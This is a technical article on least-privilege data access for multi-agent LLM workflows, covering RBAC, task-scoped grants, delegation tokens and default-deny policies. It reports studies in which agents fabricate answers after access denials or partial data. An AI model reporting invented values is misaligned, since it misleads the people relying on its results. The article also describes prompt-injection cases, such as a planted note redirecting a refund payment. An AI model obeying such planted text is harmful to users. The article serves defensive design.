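Keeping the grant puts the address into 99 prompts that don't need it. Dropping the grant is safest for the data, but the one unusual case must then go to a person, or Researcher will decide it without the comparison. Granting access on request seems best for a sensitive property that an agent rarely needs, provided that something other than the agent approves the request. For a harmless property such as `goal`, keeping the grant would be simpler. A rule that drops every grant used less often than some threshold can't distinguish these cases, because how often an agent reads a property doesn't indicate how sensitive it is.

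In this case, a better solution than all three is to have ordinary code compare the two addresses and store only "match" or "no match" in the state. Researcher then never needs the address, and the row for `customer.email` in the table of needed reads can stay empty.

Logs can also miss a real need. If an agent needs a property in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* logged runs never show it is

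(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent needs a property in 1% of runs, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance that it won't appear in the logs of 100 runs. A team would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Before enforcing a list of properties drawn from logs, the team can run it in report-only mode, which records the reads the list would block but still allows them.

AgentGuardian tests log mining on tool calls. Abaev and colleagues recorded 60 harmless runs of each of two multi-agent applications, a research assistant and an IT support system. AgentGuardian learned from these runs which tool may follow which, which input patterns each tool accepts, and the normal ranges for attributes such as time of day and input length. The researchers then tested each application on 40 more harmless runs and 10 with misleading inputs or instructions.

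The learned policies missed 2 of the 20 misleading cases and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 harmless ones, or 10% of each. Half of the wrongly blocked runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half departed from the workflows in the training logs. AgentGuardian also flagged another six harmless runs that failed because the model generated nonexistent file names or chose irrelevant tools, but these were counted separately. The rate of missed attacks is very uncertain because there were only 20 misleading cases.

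The published example of a learned rule is a good reason to have people review such rules. According to its caption, the rule limits a file-reading tool to text files in two folders. But the printed pattern has a third alternative that accepts any path without spaces, so the tool could also read text files in other folders.

These results concern tool calls and their inputs, so the error rates do not carry over to reads of state. The method carries over fairly well and is easier in one respect. AgentGuardian has to generalise from observed inputs to new ones, and with only 10 samples it produced a pattern for one tool that accepted practically any text. Property paths form a short, fixed list, so a read policy does not need to generalise. However, more samples made AgentGuardian's patterns stricter, whereas more logs can only lengthen a list of observed reads. A read policy built from logs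 therefore becomes more complete over time, but it also includes more accidental reads.

### Computing reads from the task

A fixed list of permissions has to cover every task the agent might receive. A system that computes permissions when someone assigns a task can grant only what that task requires. It reads the text of the task and produces a set of grants for that task alone.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this for tool credentials. In his design, an agent receives a permission only if three components agree:

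- A fixed ceiling for each department contains everything its role might need.
- A classifier predicts which permissions the task text requires.
- A set of prohibitions removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email, except in departments whose work requires both.

Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. He trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own machines, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, which was given six examples in its prompt.

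| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one excess grant | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with at least one missing grant | 21% | 11% |
| Precision (share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over permissions) | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The small model granted less unnecessary access, while the large one blocked less legitimate work. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for enforcing such a system in a company: fewer than 10% of tasks could have a missing grant, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

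Noyan's main result compares how much risk each component removes. High-risk permissions count 3, medium-risk ones 2 and low-risk ones 1, so an agent with all 15 permissions has a total of 31. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this total on average, and the ceilings together with the classifier removed 84.4%. Adding the prohibitions removed no further risk. When he removed the classifier to simulate a bypass, the prohibitions reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

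The 84.4% figure also counts permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the configuration behind the figure, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The comparison is still strong evidence that a role is too coarse a unit for deciding which permissions a single task needs.

Some of this applies to reads of state, since the broadest permission in the experiment, `database_read`, caused a quarter of all excess grants. Noyan thinks better classifiers would not help much here, because one label covers both harmless and sensitive data, and he proposes splitting it by sensitivity. Property-level grants would divide it further, but the classifier would then have to choose among many more labels from the same text. This could well cause more errors, though the experiment did not measure it.

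The refund workflow would gain little from the method. Its `goal` is always "Resolve refund request" and a number, so a classifier would return the same properties every time, and a fixed list provides them without the extra computation. Task-based grants are more useful for a general assistant that compares invoices in the morning and books travel in the afternoon.

The method also fails if an attacker can influence the text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended, and that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous even without manipulation. Noyan's test tasks were all legitimate, so his results do not measure this risk. In the refund workflow, a classifier could safely use `goal` but not `ticket.text`, which a stranger writes. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding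 agent that takes this precaution. The system predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. When the agent later delegates work, the system filters the permissions that the agent requests for the sub-agent.

### Letting the agent request more

The last method starts with a small set of grants and adds to it during the run. The agent submits a property's path and perhaps a reason, and the system returns a temporary grant or a refusal. The agent must know what it can ask for, so it needs a directory of property names without their values. A name such as `customer.fraud_flag` may be too revealing to include.

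A person can decide on each request, but frequent interruptions take time and encourage careless approval. A language model is faster, though the text that misled the agent may mislead the model as well. MetaPermit, a system by Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divides the decision between a model and fixed rules. For each tool call that the agent proposes, a model fills in five attributes from short lists of permitted values:

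- whether the user wants an action or only a conversation
- how clear the request is
- how risky the action is
- whether the tool serves the user's goal
- whether the request justifies the call's inputs

Fixed rules then allow or refuse the call, refusing by default. In the researchers' example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a planted note contains an instruction to pay Eve instead. The payment tool fits Alice's goal, but paying Eve does not fit her request, so the rules refuse the call. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can then pay Bob.

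Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases with each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.49% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit, while the share of user tasks completed fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and task completion from 62.77% to 53.92%. The researchers found that the agent had not carried out the attacker's call in any of the six remaining successes. With both models, agents completed fewer tasks under two competing defences than under MetaPermit. Most of the drop in task completion with MetaPermit came from open-ended work such as shopping, where completion with Qwen3-235B fell from 45.11% to 9.33%.

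MetaPermit's decisions were also less stable than the paper's claim of "31% more consistent" suggests. When the researchers submitted each of 50 queries 20 times, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly. The 31% is the relative difference between those figures.

MetaPermit also judges tool calls, so it can check each read without modification if an agent reads state through a tool such as `read_state`. Its success rates are weak evidence of how well it would prevent excess reads, because the benchmarks count completed attacks, not unnecessary data that agents read. Reads are probably also harder to judge. A payment to the wrong payee visibly conflicts with the user's request, but a justification for a read, such as "I need the email address to verify the sender", sounds reasonable whether or not an attacker is behind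 it.

An agent can accumulate too much access even when each authorization decision is correct. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at each check from least privilege over the whole life cycle. If Researcher receives `customer.email` for one comparison and keeps the grant, every later read passes the check even though Researcher no longer needs the address. Temporary grants should therefore expire at the end of the turn or run. Expiry stops future reads but doesn't remove an address already in the context window, so the system must also start the next turn with a fresh context.

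### When different plans need different data

All of these methods treat the agent's needs as something to discover. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) object that these needs depend on the agent's plan, which the agent often chooses itself. In their example, an assistant preparing a report could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require all of its permissions, even though the first would produce an adequate report with less disclosure.

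Researcher could face the same choice. To find out whether Dana has claimed refunds before, it could look through `order.history` or search old tickets for the address in `customer.email`. If both work, the removal test counts neither property as needed, because the agent can manage without either one. But the agent fails when both are removed. Log mining can grant more than the agent needs, because if some runs used the history and others the address, the mined policy includes both. Zhang and colleagues avoid the first problem by allowing a task to have several valid minimum scopes.

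There may be no single smallest set of properties that meets an agent's needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes two permissions that are each minimal and sufficient, although neither covers everything the other does. Microsoft's ranking of privileges puts both at the same level. Choosing between them requires a further judgement, such as whether order histories or email addresses are more sensitive.

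MiniScope, a 2025 framework for agents that call tools, assigns costs to permissions and uses an optimisation program to select a set that covers the agent's proposed plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfect optimiser grants too much access if the plan is needlessly intrusive.

They would bring permissions into the choice of plan. Let Π be the plans that complete the task well enough, *A*(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions the agent already has. The agent should first look for a plan that satisfies

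π ∈ Π and *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

If several plans qualify, the system should weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, its cost, and the effort it demands of the user. If none qualifies, the system can request a specific extra permission or offer a more modest result. When two plans expose different kinds of data and neither is clearly better, it can present both with their trade-offs.

An agent may need to see some data before it knows which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest *staged authorization*, in which the agent first gets limited access for exploration and needs separate approval for any further access. Researcher could start with the order history and request the email address only if the history doesn't answer the question.

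The survey doesn't test these proposals. The first seems the most robust because an enforcement point can refuse any read outside *G*, whatever plan the agent prefers. Choosing the least intrusive plan within *G* depends on the agent, however, and the PrivacyPeek results give little reason to expect agents to do it unprompted.

In a workflow like the refund example, the developer can choose in advance to include `order.history` in Researcher's template and leave out `customer.email`. Researcher then loses a second way to answer the question, and a case that the order history cannot resolve needs a person or a request for more access. The developer cannot make that choice in a template for an agent that plans freely across many kinds of task, and the initial grants in effect determine which plans the agent can use.

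## What role-based access control contributes

Once a team knows which properties each agent needs, it has to record the grants in a form that people can check and that stays correct as agents come and go. Many organisations solve the same problem for their employees with *role-based access control* (RBAC). A *role* is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to principals as a unit. Much of RBAC carries over to agents, but its designers had people with jobs in mind, and some of their assumptions fail for software that may exist for only a few seconds.

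### From job functions to a formal model

Multi-user computer systems already had roles in the 1970s. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) formally defined the idea in *Role-Based Access Controls*. They argued against relying on *discretionary access control*, in which users can pass their access on to others. In a hospital or company, they wrote, the data usually belongs to the organisation, so a doctor who may prescribe medicine should not be able to pass that permission on to a nurse.

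Role-based access control has three basic rules. A user must have an active role to act, must be authorized to take that role, and can carry out only the transactions it permits. A transaction, such as a savings deposit, is a program together with the data it uses. The rules therefore control which transactions a user can carry out, while each program's designers decide what data it can access.

An optional fourth rule checks whether a role may access certain data in a certain way, so that a doctor can read and write a prescription file while a pharmacist can only read it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this rule might help with confidentiality, but they were mainly concerned with data integrity, where they expected it to add overhead and little benefit. For agents that share state, this rule matters most because it is the only one that controls reads directly.

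Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out a family of models. The base model has users *U*, roles *R*, permissions *P* and sessions *S*. For simplicity, a user is a human being, although the paper notes that the concept could include "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Two relations connect the sets:

- *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, the user assignment, contains a pair for each role that a user has.
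- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, the permission assignment, contains a pair for each permission that a role has.

A *session* is a period in which one user works with some or all of their roles active. If roles(*s*) is the set of active roles in session *s*, the user's permissions in that session are

perms(*s*) = {*p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* ∈ roles(*s*)}

The extended models add role hierarchies, constraints or both. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) kept this structure but required the base model and made the rest optional. According to NIST, the US standards committee INCITS adopted the proposal in 2004 as INCITS 359.

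### Roles for the refund workflow

Six roles can cover the 17 reads that the five refund agents need:

| Role | Read grants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_reader` | `goal`, `ticket.text` | Intake, Researcher |
| `investigator` | `order.total`, `order.history` | Researcher |
| `case_reader` | `goal`, `research_notes`, `refund.decision` | Writer, Supervisor |
| `correspondent` | `customer.name` | Writer |
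| `reviewer` | `draft_reply` | Supervisor |
| `payer` | `customer.card_token`, `order.total`, `refund.decision` | Payments |

In a session where Writer has both of its roles active, the formula gives

{`goal`, `research_notes`, `refund.decision`} ∪ {`customer.name`}

These are exactly the four properties Writer needs. The other agents also come out right, with no excess grants.

For five agents, roles require more entries than direct grants. The table contains 12 grants and 8 assignments, or 20 entries, while granting access to each agent directly takes 17. Roles require fewer entries when the shop runs many copies of each agent as separate principals. With 100 copies of each, direct grants need 1,700 entries and the six roles need 12 + 800 = 812. One role per type of agent would need 17 + 500 = 517, because each copy would need only one assignment.

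Even in a small workflow, sessions can keep the card token from Payments until the shop approves a refund. Suppose the team splits `payer` into `decision_reader`, which covers `refund.decision`, and `card_payer`, which covers the other two properties. The workflow engine starts Payments with only `decision_reader` active and adds `card_payer` after an approval. If the shop refuses 30 of 100 requests, the token enters 70 prompts instead of 100.

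Sandhu and colleagues recommend that people keep a powerful role inactive until they need it, but their base model lets the user decide when to activate it. An agent that can activate its own roles effectively has all of them all the time, because an injected instruction can cause it to switch any of them on. The engine therefore has to decide when to activate an agent's roles.

### Seniority is a poor guide to what an agent needs

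In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. A physician role, for example, inherits the permissions of the health-care provider role. The session formula then also includes the permissions of any role junior to an active one. In the refund workflow, `investigator` could inherit from `ticket_reader`, so Researcher would need only one role assignment.

Hierarchies usually follow an organisation's lines of authority, so a developer might well put Supervisor at the top, above the roles of the other four agents. Supervisor could then read nine of the ten properties, all except `customer.email`, although it needs only four. The five excess grants include the card token and `ticket.text`, which would expose Supervisor directly to any instructions hidden in a customer's message.

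Sandhu and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which test engineers may have good reasons to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. They suggest *private roles*, whose permissions the senior role does not inherit. For agents that share state, it seems safer to have no inheritance by default and add it only where the senior agent needs every property that the junior one reads. Researcher and Intake meet that condition, but Supervisor does not meet it for any of the other agents.

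### Separation of duty

RBAC can also forbid combinations of roles. Under *separation of duty*, no one can complete a sensitive process alone. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example is a payment, which one person initiates and another authorizes.

The proposed NIST standard expresses the static form of this rule as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least 2. No user may have *n* or more of the roles in *rs*. In the refund workflow, let `decider` be a role that can write `refund.decision`, and let `payer` include permission to call the refund tool. The constraint

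({`decider`, `payer`}, 2)

then stops anyone from assigning both roles to one agent. A hierarchy could undermine it, since a senior role might inherit from both. The standard therefore counts inherited roles as well as assigned ones.

A dynamic rule is more flexible. It might let one person have both roles as long as they never authorize a payment they initiated. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought a static rule could be too rigid for businesses and might cost them more than the fraud it prevents. That objection is weaker for agents, because a second agent is far cheaper than a second employee. The static rule is also easier to check, since it depends only on the role assignments.

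Sandhu and colleagues describe related constraints on permissions, which receive less attention but suit shared state well. One limits how many roles can contain a given permission. If only one role can have permission to read `customer.card_token`, the system rejects any attempt to add that permission to a second role, such as `case_reader`, no matter who makes the mistake.

Separation of duty has a weakness when applied to agents. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that it works by making fraud require collusion, and that organisations make collusion less likely by choosing people with different skills or divergent interests. Two agents that run on the same model have no divergent interests, and the text that deceives one may deceive the other. Sandhu and colleagues warn that the controls fail if one individual has two user identifiers, and two agents with the same model and inputs come close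 to that case.

The refund workflow separates approving refunds from paying them mostly through the read policy, which withholds `ticket.text` from Payments. If a hidden instruction causes the deciding agent to write `approved`, Payments will still return the money. The separation stops a compromised agent from approving a refund and paying it out by itself, but Payments or some ordinary code would also have to check the decision against independent evidence, such as the order's total and the amount already refunded, to catch a wrong approval.

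### Reviewing who can read what

For an organisation that wants to know its exposure, the strongest argument for roles is that someone can review them. Sandhu and colleagues illustrate this with Unix, where administrators can easily list the members of a user group but generally have to search the whole file system to find out what the group may access. A proper role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to list, and only a few people should be able to change either.

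The 2001 proposal requires functions that list a role's members and a user's roles. Functions that list the *permissions* of a role or a user are optional, because many accepted RBAC systems lacked them. A product could therefore conform to the proposal and still be unable to list the properties that Writer may read. A reviewer checking least-privilege reads needs that list most, so a team should test whether a product can produce it before choosing one.

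### Where agents differ from employees

Agents can be numerous and short-lived. If the shop handles 1,000 tickets a day and creates five new agents for each, the engine makes eight role assignments per ticket, or 8,000 a day. Roles work well under these conditions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn called them "the only logical choice" for organisations with high staff turnover, because the permissions stay in place while the people change. But no administrator can approve that many assignments, so the code that makes them becomes part of the policy, and a reviewer has to check it along with the six roles.

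The user that holds permissions has to be an agent in a particular run, not a language model, because the same model may act as Researcher in one call and as Payments in the next. An agent also shouldn't change roles in the middle of a conversation. In the proposed standard's example, a cashier must drop that role before acting as cashier supervisor, which forces them to close the cash drawer. Similarly, an agent should start a fresh context before changing roles, as it should when a temporary grant expires.

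The most serious mismatch is that an agent's task can change much faster than a person's job. RBAC relies on stable roles, and in an article on adding attributes to it, Kuhn and colleagues report that RBAC is often criticized as inflexible in rapidly changing domains. Noyan's experiment is consistent with that criticism. His department ceilings, which work much like roles, removed far less risk alone than when combined with a classifier that examined the task.

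Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, use roles only to set a lasting outer limit on what an agent may do. Within that limit, they recommend giving the agent only the tools for its current step, so that an agent adding up costs has a calculator but cannot send email. The same division works for reads. If *G*ᵣ is the set of grants in the agent's role and *G*ₜ is the set its current task requires, the agent receives *G*ᵣ ∩ *G*ₜ, so a mistake in *G*ₜ can never give it access beyond its role. Support for roles in agent frameworks was still patchy when the guide appeared, and they note that CrewAI, one of the frameworks they cover, had not implemented them.

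### Role explosion

Suppose the shop expands to three regions and divides its cases into ordinary and sensitive ones. Each agent should read only cases from its own region and sensitivity level. With one role per function, the shop now needs

5 functions × 3 regions × 2 sensitivity levels = 30 roles

The 17 grants become 17 × 6 = 102, and a fourth region would add 10 more roles. This growth in roles is called *role explosion*. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, warn that large organisations may need thousands of roles when permissions depend on changing circumstances such as the time of day.

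Having 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 roles, with each agent holding one of each kind, is not enough because the permissions of active roles add up under the session formula. An agent with a `writer` role and a `europe` role can therefore read everything that *either* role permits. The shop wants it to read only what *both* permit, and core RBAC can express that only by creating a separate role for the combination.

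Limiting agents to single cases greatly increases the number of plain roles needed. If all tickets are in one database, the Writer agent should see only the customer on its own ticket. To enforce this with plain roles, the shop would need a new set of roles for every ticket.

Attribute-based access control avoids the multiplication because its rules can compare an agent's attributes with a record's. For the expanded shop, one rule could be:

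```
allow read if
  property is in grants[agent.function]
  and agent.region = record.region
  and agent.level = record.level
  and agent.ticket = record.ticket
```

The `grants` table still has its original 17 entries. Adding a region requires only a new value for the region attribute, not a new rule, and the last line handles any number of tickets.

Attributes make access harder to review. With roles, a reviewer who wants to know which agents can read the card token finds the roles with that grant and lists their members. With attributes, the answer depends on combinations of values. There are 30 kinds of agent and 6 kinds of record, so a complete check of one property covers 180 cases, even without considering tickets. A person can see what the short rule above does without testing every case, but that gets difficult when dozens of rules interact. If a rule depends on the time or on `refund.decision`,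 the list of agents with access may also be out of date a minute later. The attributes also need protection against tampering, like any value that a condition tests.

The rule above combines the two models. The function works as a role and sets the maximum access, and the remaining conditions can only reduce it. A reviewer who reads the 17 entries knows the most that any agent could see, though not what it can see at a given moment. INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), a companion standard to INCITS 359, also covers dynamic constraints on roles and aims to keep some of RBAC's advantages for review. For most agent workflows, combining the models seems a better starting point than using either alone.

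### Delegation to sub-agents

Agents often start other agents to do part of their work. The 1992 model offers little help in deciding what permissions these sub-agents should get, since it was meant to stop users from passing on permissions at their own discretion. A safe rule is to give a sub-agent only those of its parent's permissions that its part of the task requires.

Say an employee starts the refund workflow, and Researcher creates a sub-agent to count the customer's earlier refunds. The sub-agent needs only `order.history`, but the employee is allowed to read all ten properties on every ticket in the region.

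| What the sub-agent receives | Readable properties on this ticket | Excess | Other tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the employee may read | 10 | 9 | All in the region |
| Everything Researcher may read | 4 | 3 | None |
| `order.history` only | 1 | 0 | None |

Letting agents inherit the user's full access is convenient, since they can then read anything the user could look up by hand. It is also risky, because an agent might obey an instruction hidden in a customer's message, which the user would not do, and then use the user's access on the attacker's behalf (a case of the *confused deputy* problem). The user's permissions still make a sensible upper limit. Zhou and Zhang define a task's grant as a part of the user's authority that organisational policy limits further.

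If one engine runs the whole workflow, it can store each agent's grants and compute the subset itself. When agents run on separate services, the permissions have to travel with the request. *Attenuated tokens* make this possible. An attenuated token is a credential that its holder can restrict further but cannot widen. One well-known design, the macaroon, uses a keyed hash function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. It works as follows:

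1. The state service has a secret key *K*. It gives Researcher a token with an identifier *t*, which stands for Researcher's four grants on this ticket, and the signature σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, *t*).
2. Researcher's program adds the restriction *c*₁, "only `order.history`", and computes σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁). It passes *t*, *c*₁ and σ₁ to the sub-agent but keeps σ₀.
3. The sub-agent presents its token with each read. The service recomputes the signatures from *K*, compares the result with σ₁, and checks the request against the original grants and every restriction.

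The sub-agent can add a further restriction before it passes the token on. It cannot remove *c*₁, because it would need σ₀ and has no practical way to compute σ₀ from σ₁. If *G*₀ is the original set of grants and *C*ᵢ the set of reads that restriction *i* allows, the token after *n* restrictions permits

*G*ₙ = *G*₀ ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

An agent with several roles has the permissions of all of them. A token, however, allows only what all its restrictions permit, so delegating it cannot add permissions. The token must stay out of the shared state and the model's context, because anyone who obtains a simple token of this kind can use it.

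Attenuation guarantees that a delegated token carries no more permissions than the original, but it may still carry more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with a step that selects permissions by their meaning. They point out that this selection may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only prevents later delegation from expanding it. If Researcher passes on its token without adding restrictions, every signature is valid, but the sub-agent has three grants it doesn't need.

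Restrictions can also be lost between the user's grant of permission and the service that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would also deliver mail to Bob. Similarly, a state service that supports only the permission "may read orders" would drop the limit to one ticket. To prevent this, the service should refuse any token with a restriction it can't interpret.

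Limits on quantity need a shared record. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. A cap on reads, such as 50 customer records per run, fails in the same way if two sub-agents each receive a cap of 50. The system has to count both sub-agents' reads against one total, and check and reserve the remaining amount in a single step.

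Withdrawing access is also difficult, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the parent still has its permissions. Short expiry times limit the damage. Zhou and Zhang also describe VERA, which records delegations as a graph and can revoke a single link. An agent with several parents keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

Under the subset rule, an orchestrator that starts all the other agents would need permission to read the card token merely to pass that permission to Payments. In the refund workflow, it would be able to read the same nine properties as a Supervisor at the top of a hierarchy. Separating administrative permissions from ordinary ones, as Sandhu and colleagues do, would avoid this, because an administrator can then assign a role without being able to use it. The orchestrator could have permission to start Payments, while the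 engine gives Payments its role directly. The engine would also have to determine which program runs as Payments. Otherwise, a compromised orchestrator could get the role for an agent of its own and have it report the token back.

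## Default-deny and default-allow

Grants, roles and tokens record decisions that someone has already made, but a policy must also cover reads that nobody considered, such as reads of a field that a developer added yesterday. Under *default-deny*, the system refuses a read unless a rule permits it, and under *default-allow*, it permits a read unless a rule forbids it. A system applies a default in at least four situations, and it may deny in some and allow in others.

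### Four places where a default applies

| Situation | Example | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent without any rules | The shop adds a Translator agent | It reads nothing | It reads the whole state |
| A property that no rule names | A developer adds `customer.bank_account` | No agent reads it | Every agent reads it |
| A request that no rule matches | Writer asks for `order.total` | The system refuses | The system permits |
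| An error in the policy check | The policy server times out | The agent gets no data | The agent gets unfiltered data |

Writer's request for `order.total` is a case of its own because the policy mentions both Writer and that property, just never together.

Many systems combine default-deny and default-allow. A shop might admit only agents with approved credentials, then remove the card token and email address from what they see. This system denies agents by default but allows fields by default, so an approved agent can read any new field that isn't on the removal list.

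Whether an agent can read untagged data can depend on how a rule is phrased. Zep's *Agent access* describes memory policies whose rules match tags that developers attach to stored data. If a rule allows finance data, a record without a tag stays hidden. But if an agent has full access except for a rule that denies restricted data, it can still read untagged records, so forgetting to tag a restricted record exposes it.

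Errors are easy to handle badly, since the convenient way to keep a workflow running is to carry on without the filter:

```python
try:
    view = build_view(agent, state)
except PolicyError:
    view = state   # the agent now reads everything
```

With this code, a policy of 17 exact grants protects nothing when the check fails, so an attacker who can make it fail can read everything. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype policy engine that refuses a request if the check throws an exception, times out or finds no matching rule. AgenticRei checks tool calls and messages between agents, but the same design works for reads of state.

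Under default-deny, a broken policy server stops the workflow. A system could instead continue with a saved copy of the policy, but the copy might still contain a grant that an administrator withdrew just before the outage. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about remembered authority checks for this reason. A refund can usually wait a few minutes, so stopping seems the better choice here.

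### The argument for fail-safe defaults

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle of fail-safe defaults to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that designers should have to justify access, not refusal, because "in a large system some objects will be inadequately considered". They also argued that a faulty rule meant to grant access tends to refuse it, which people soon notice, while a faulty rule meant to exclude someone tends to let them in, which normal use may never reveal.

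Two changes to the refund workflow test this argument. Before the changes, the team's exact policy is either 17 grants under default-deny or 33 denials under default-allow, and both permit the same reads.

The shop then adds `customer.bank_account` because it plans to offer refunds by bank transfer later. No agent needs the property yet. Under default-deny no agent can read it, but under default-allow all five can, including Intake and Researcher, which read messages from strangers. The workflow runs as before, so nobody has a reason to look for the five excess grants.

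Next, the shop adds `order.delivery_status`, which Researcher needs when a customer says a parcel never arrived. Under default-allow, Researcher can read it immediately. The other four agents can too, which probably does little harm. Under default-deny, Researcher can't handle these cases properly until someone grants it access.

The state now has 12 properties, so there are 60 possible read grants, of which the agents need 18.

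| After both changes | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reads | 17 | 60 − 33 = 27 |
| Excess grants | 0 | 9 |
| Missing grants | 1 | 0 |
| Rules needed to correct the policy | 1 grant | 9 denials |

These figures apply when every rule names a single property. A grant on the whole `customer` record would expose the bank account even under default-deny.

The 1975 argument applies well to the bank account, but it applies to the delivery status only if someone notices the missing grant. An employee who can't open a file complains to the administrator, but Researcher might treat the missing status as "not delivered" and recommend a refund for a parcel that arrived. The refund would look ordinary, and nobody would trace it to the policy.

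Developers can catch this error before the workflow runs. A script can extract the properties named in each prompt template, compare them with the agent's grants, and stop the deployment if a grant is missing. This check doesn't work for an agent that chooses what to read during the run, so the safety of default-deny depends partly on what agents do when they don't get the data they expect.

### What agents do with missing data

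In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for values that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool, then returned a response with no usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's response couldn't support, or if it declined but gave a false reason. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash under a typical deployment prompt, with 86 questions for each type of tool response.

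| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| A response without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% includes answers that passed on the placeholder as if it were the value, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]", so it overstates how often the model made up a number. The result is still evidence against placeholders in a filtered view. Omitting the property, as cycgraph does, most resembles the response without the requested field.

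The errors in this experiment were technical failures, not refusals of access. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested real refusals by the operating system, along with other tool failures, on four agents doing 30 multi-step tasks. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs, reported the problem or gave no result in 78.1%, and found the right answer in 6.6%. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

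Those rates come from different sets of tasks, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which only the content of the response changed:

| Response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated less than half as often after an explicit denial as after receiving partial data, and they gave more correct answers. Every task offered another way to find the answer, and agents were presumably more likely to look for it when they knew the first way had failed. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while the rate for the small Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 37% to 33%.

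Telling agents to be honest helps only if they receive some sign that data is missing. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent it reduced fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but when agents received partial data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Adding a stronger model to supervise the agents reduced fabrication on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. An answer calculated from incomplete rows is consistent with the rows the agent received, so checking it against them reveals no error.

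In shared state, trimmed lists are more dangerous than missing properties. If a policy removes some orders from `order.history` and Researcher counts the customer's earlier refunds, the count may be wrong without any sign of an error. The view should mark the list as incomplete, or ordinary code with access to the full list should supply the count.

Unlike a placeholder, a fixed notice can tell the agent about a restriction without revealing whether a value exists. Researcher's prompt could include the sentence "You cannot see the delivery status; if the case depends on it, mark the case unresolved." The enforcement point can generate this sentence from the policy, so the wording is the same whether or not the order has a delivery status. If a property's name is sensitive, as with `customer.fraud_flag`, the notice can be more general.

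Sethi and colleagues tested a related remedy in which the model had to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer and was told when to use `FAILED`. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% across all types of response. A program can also read the line and send failed cases to a person. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data.

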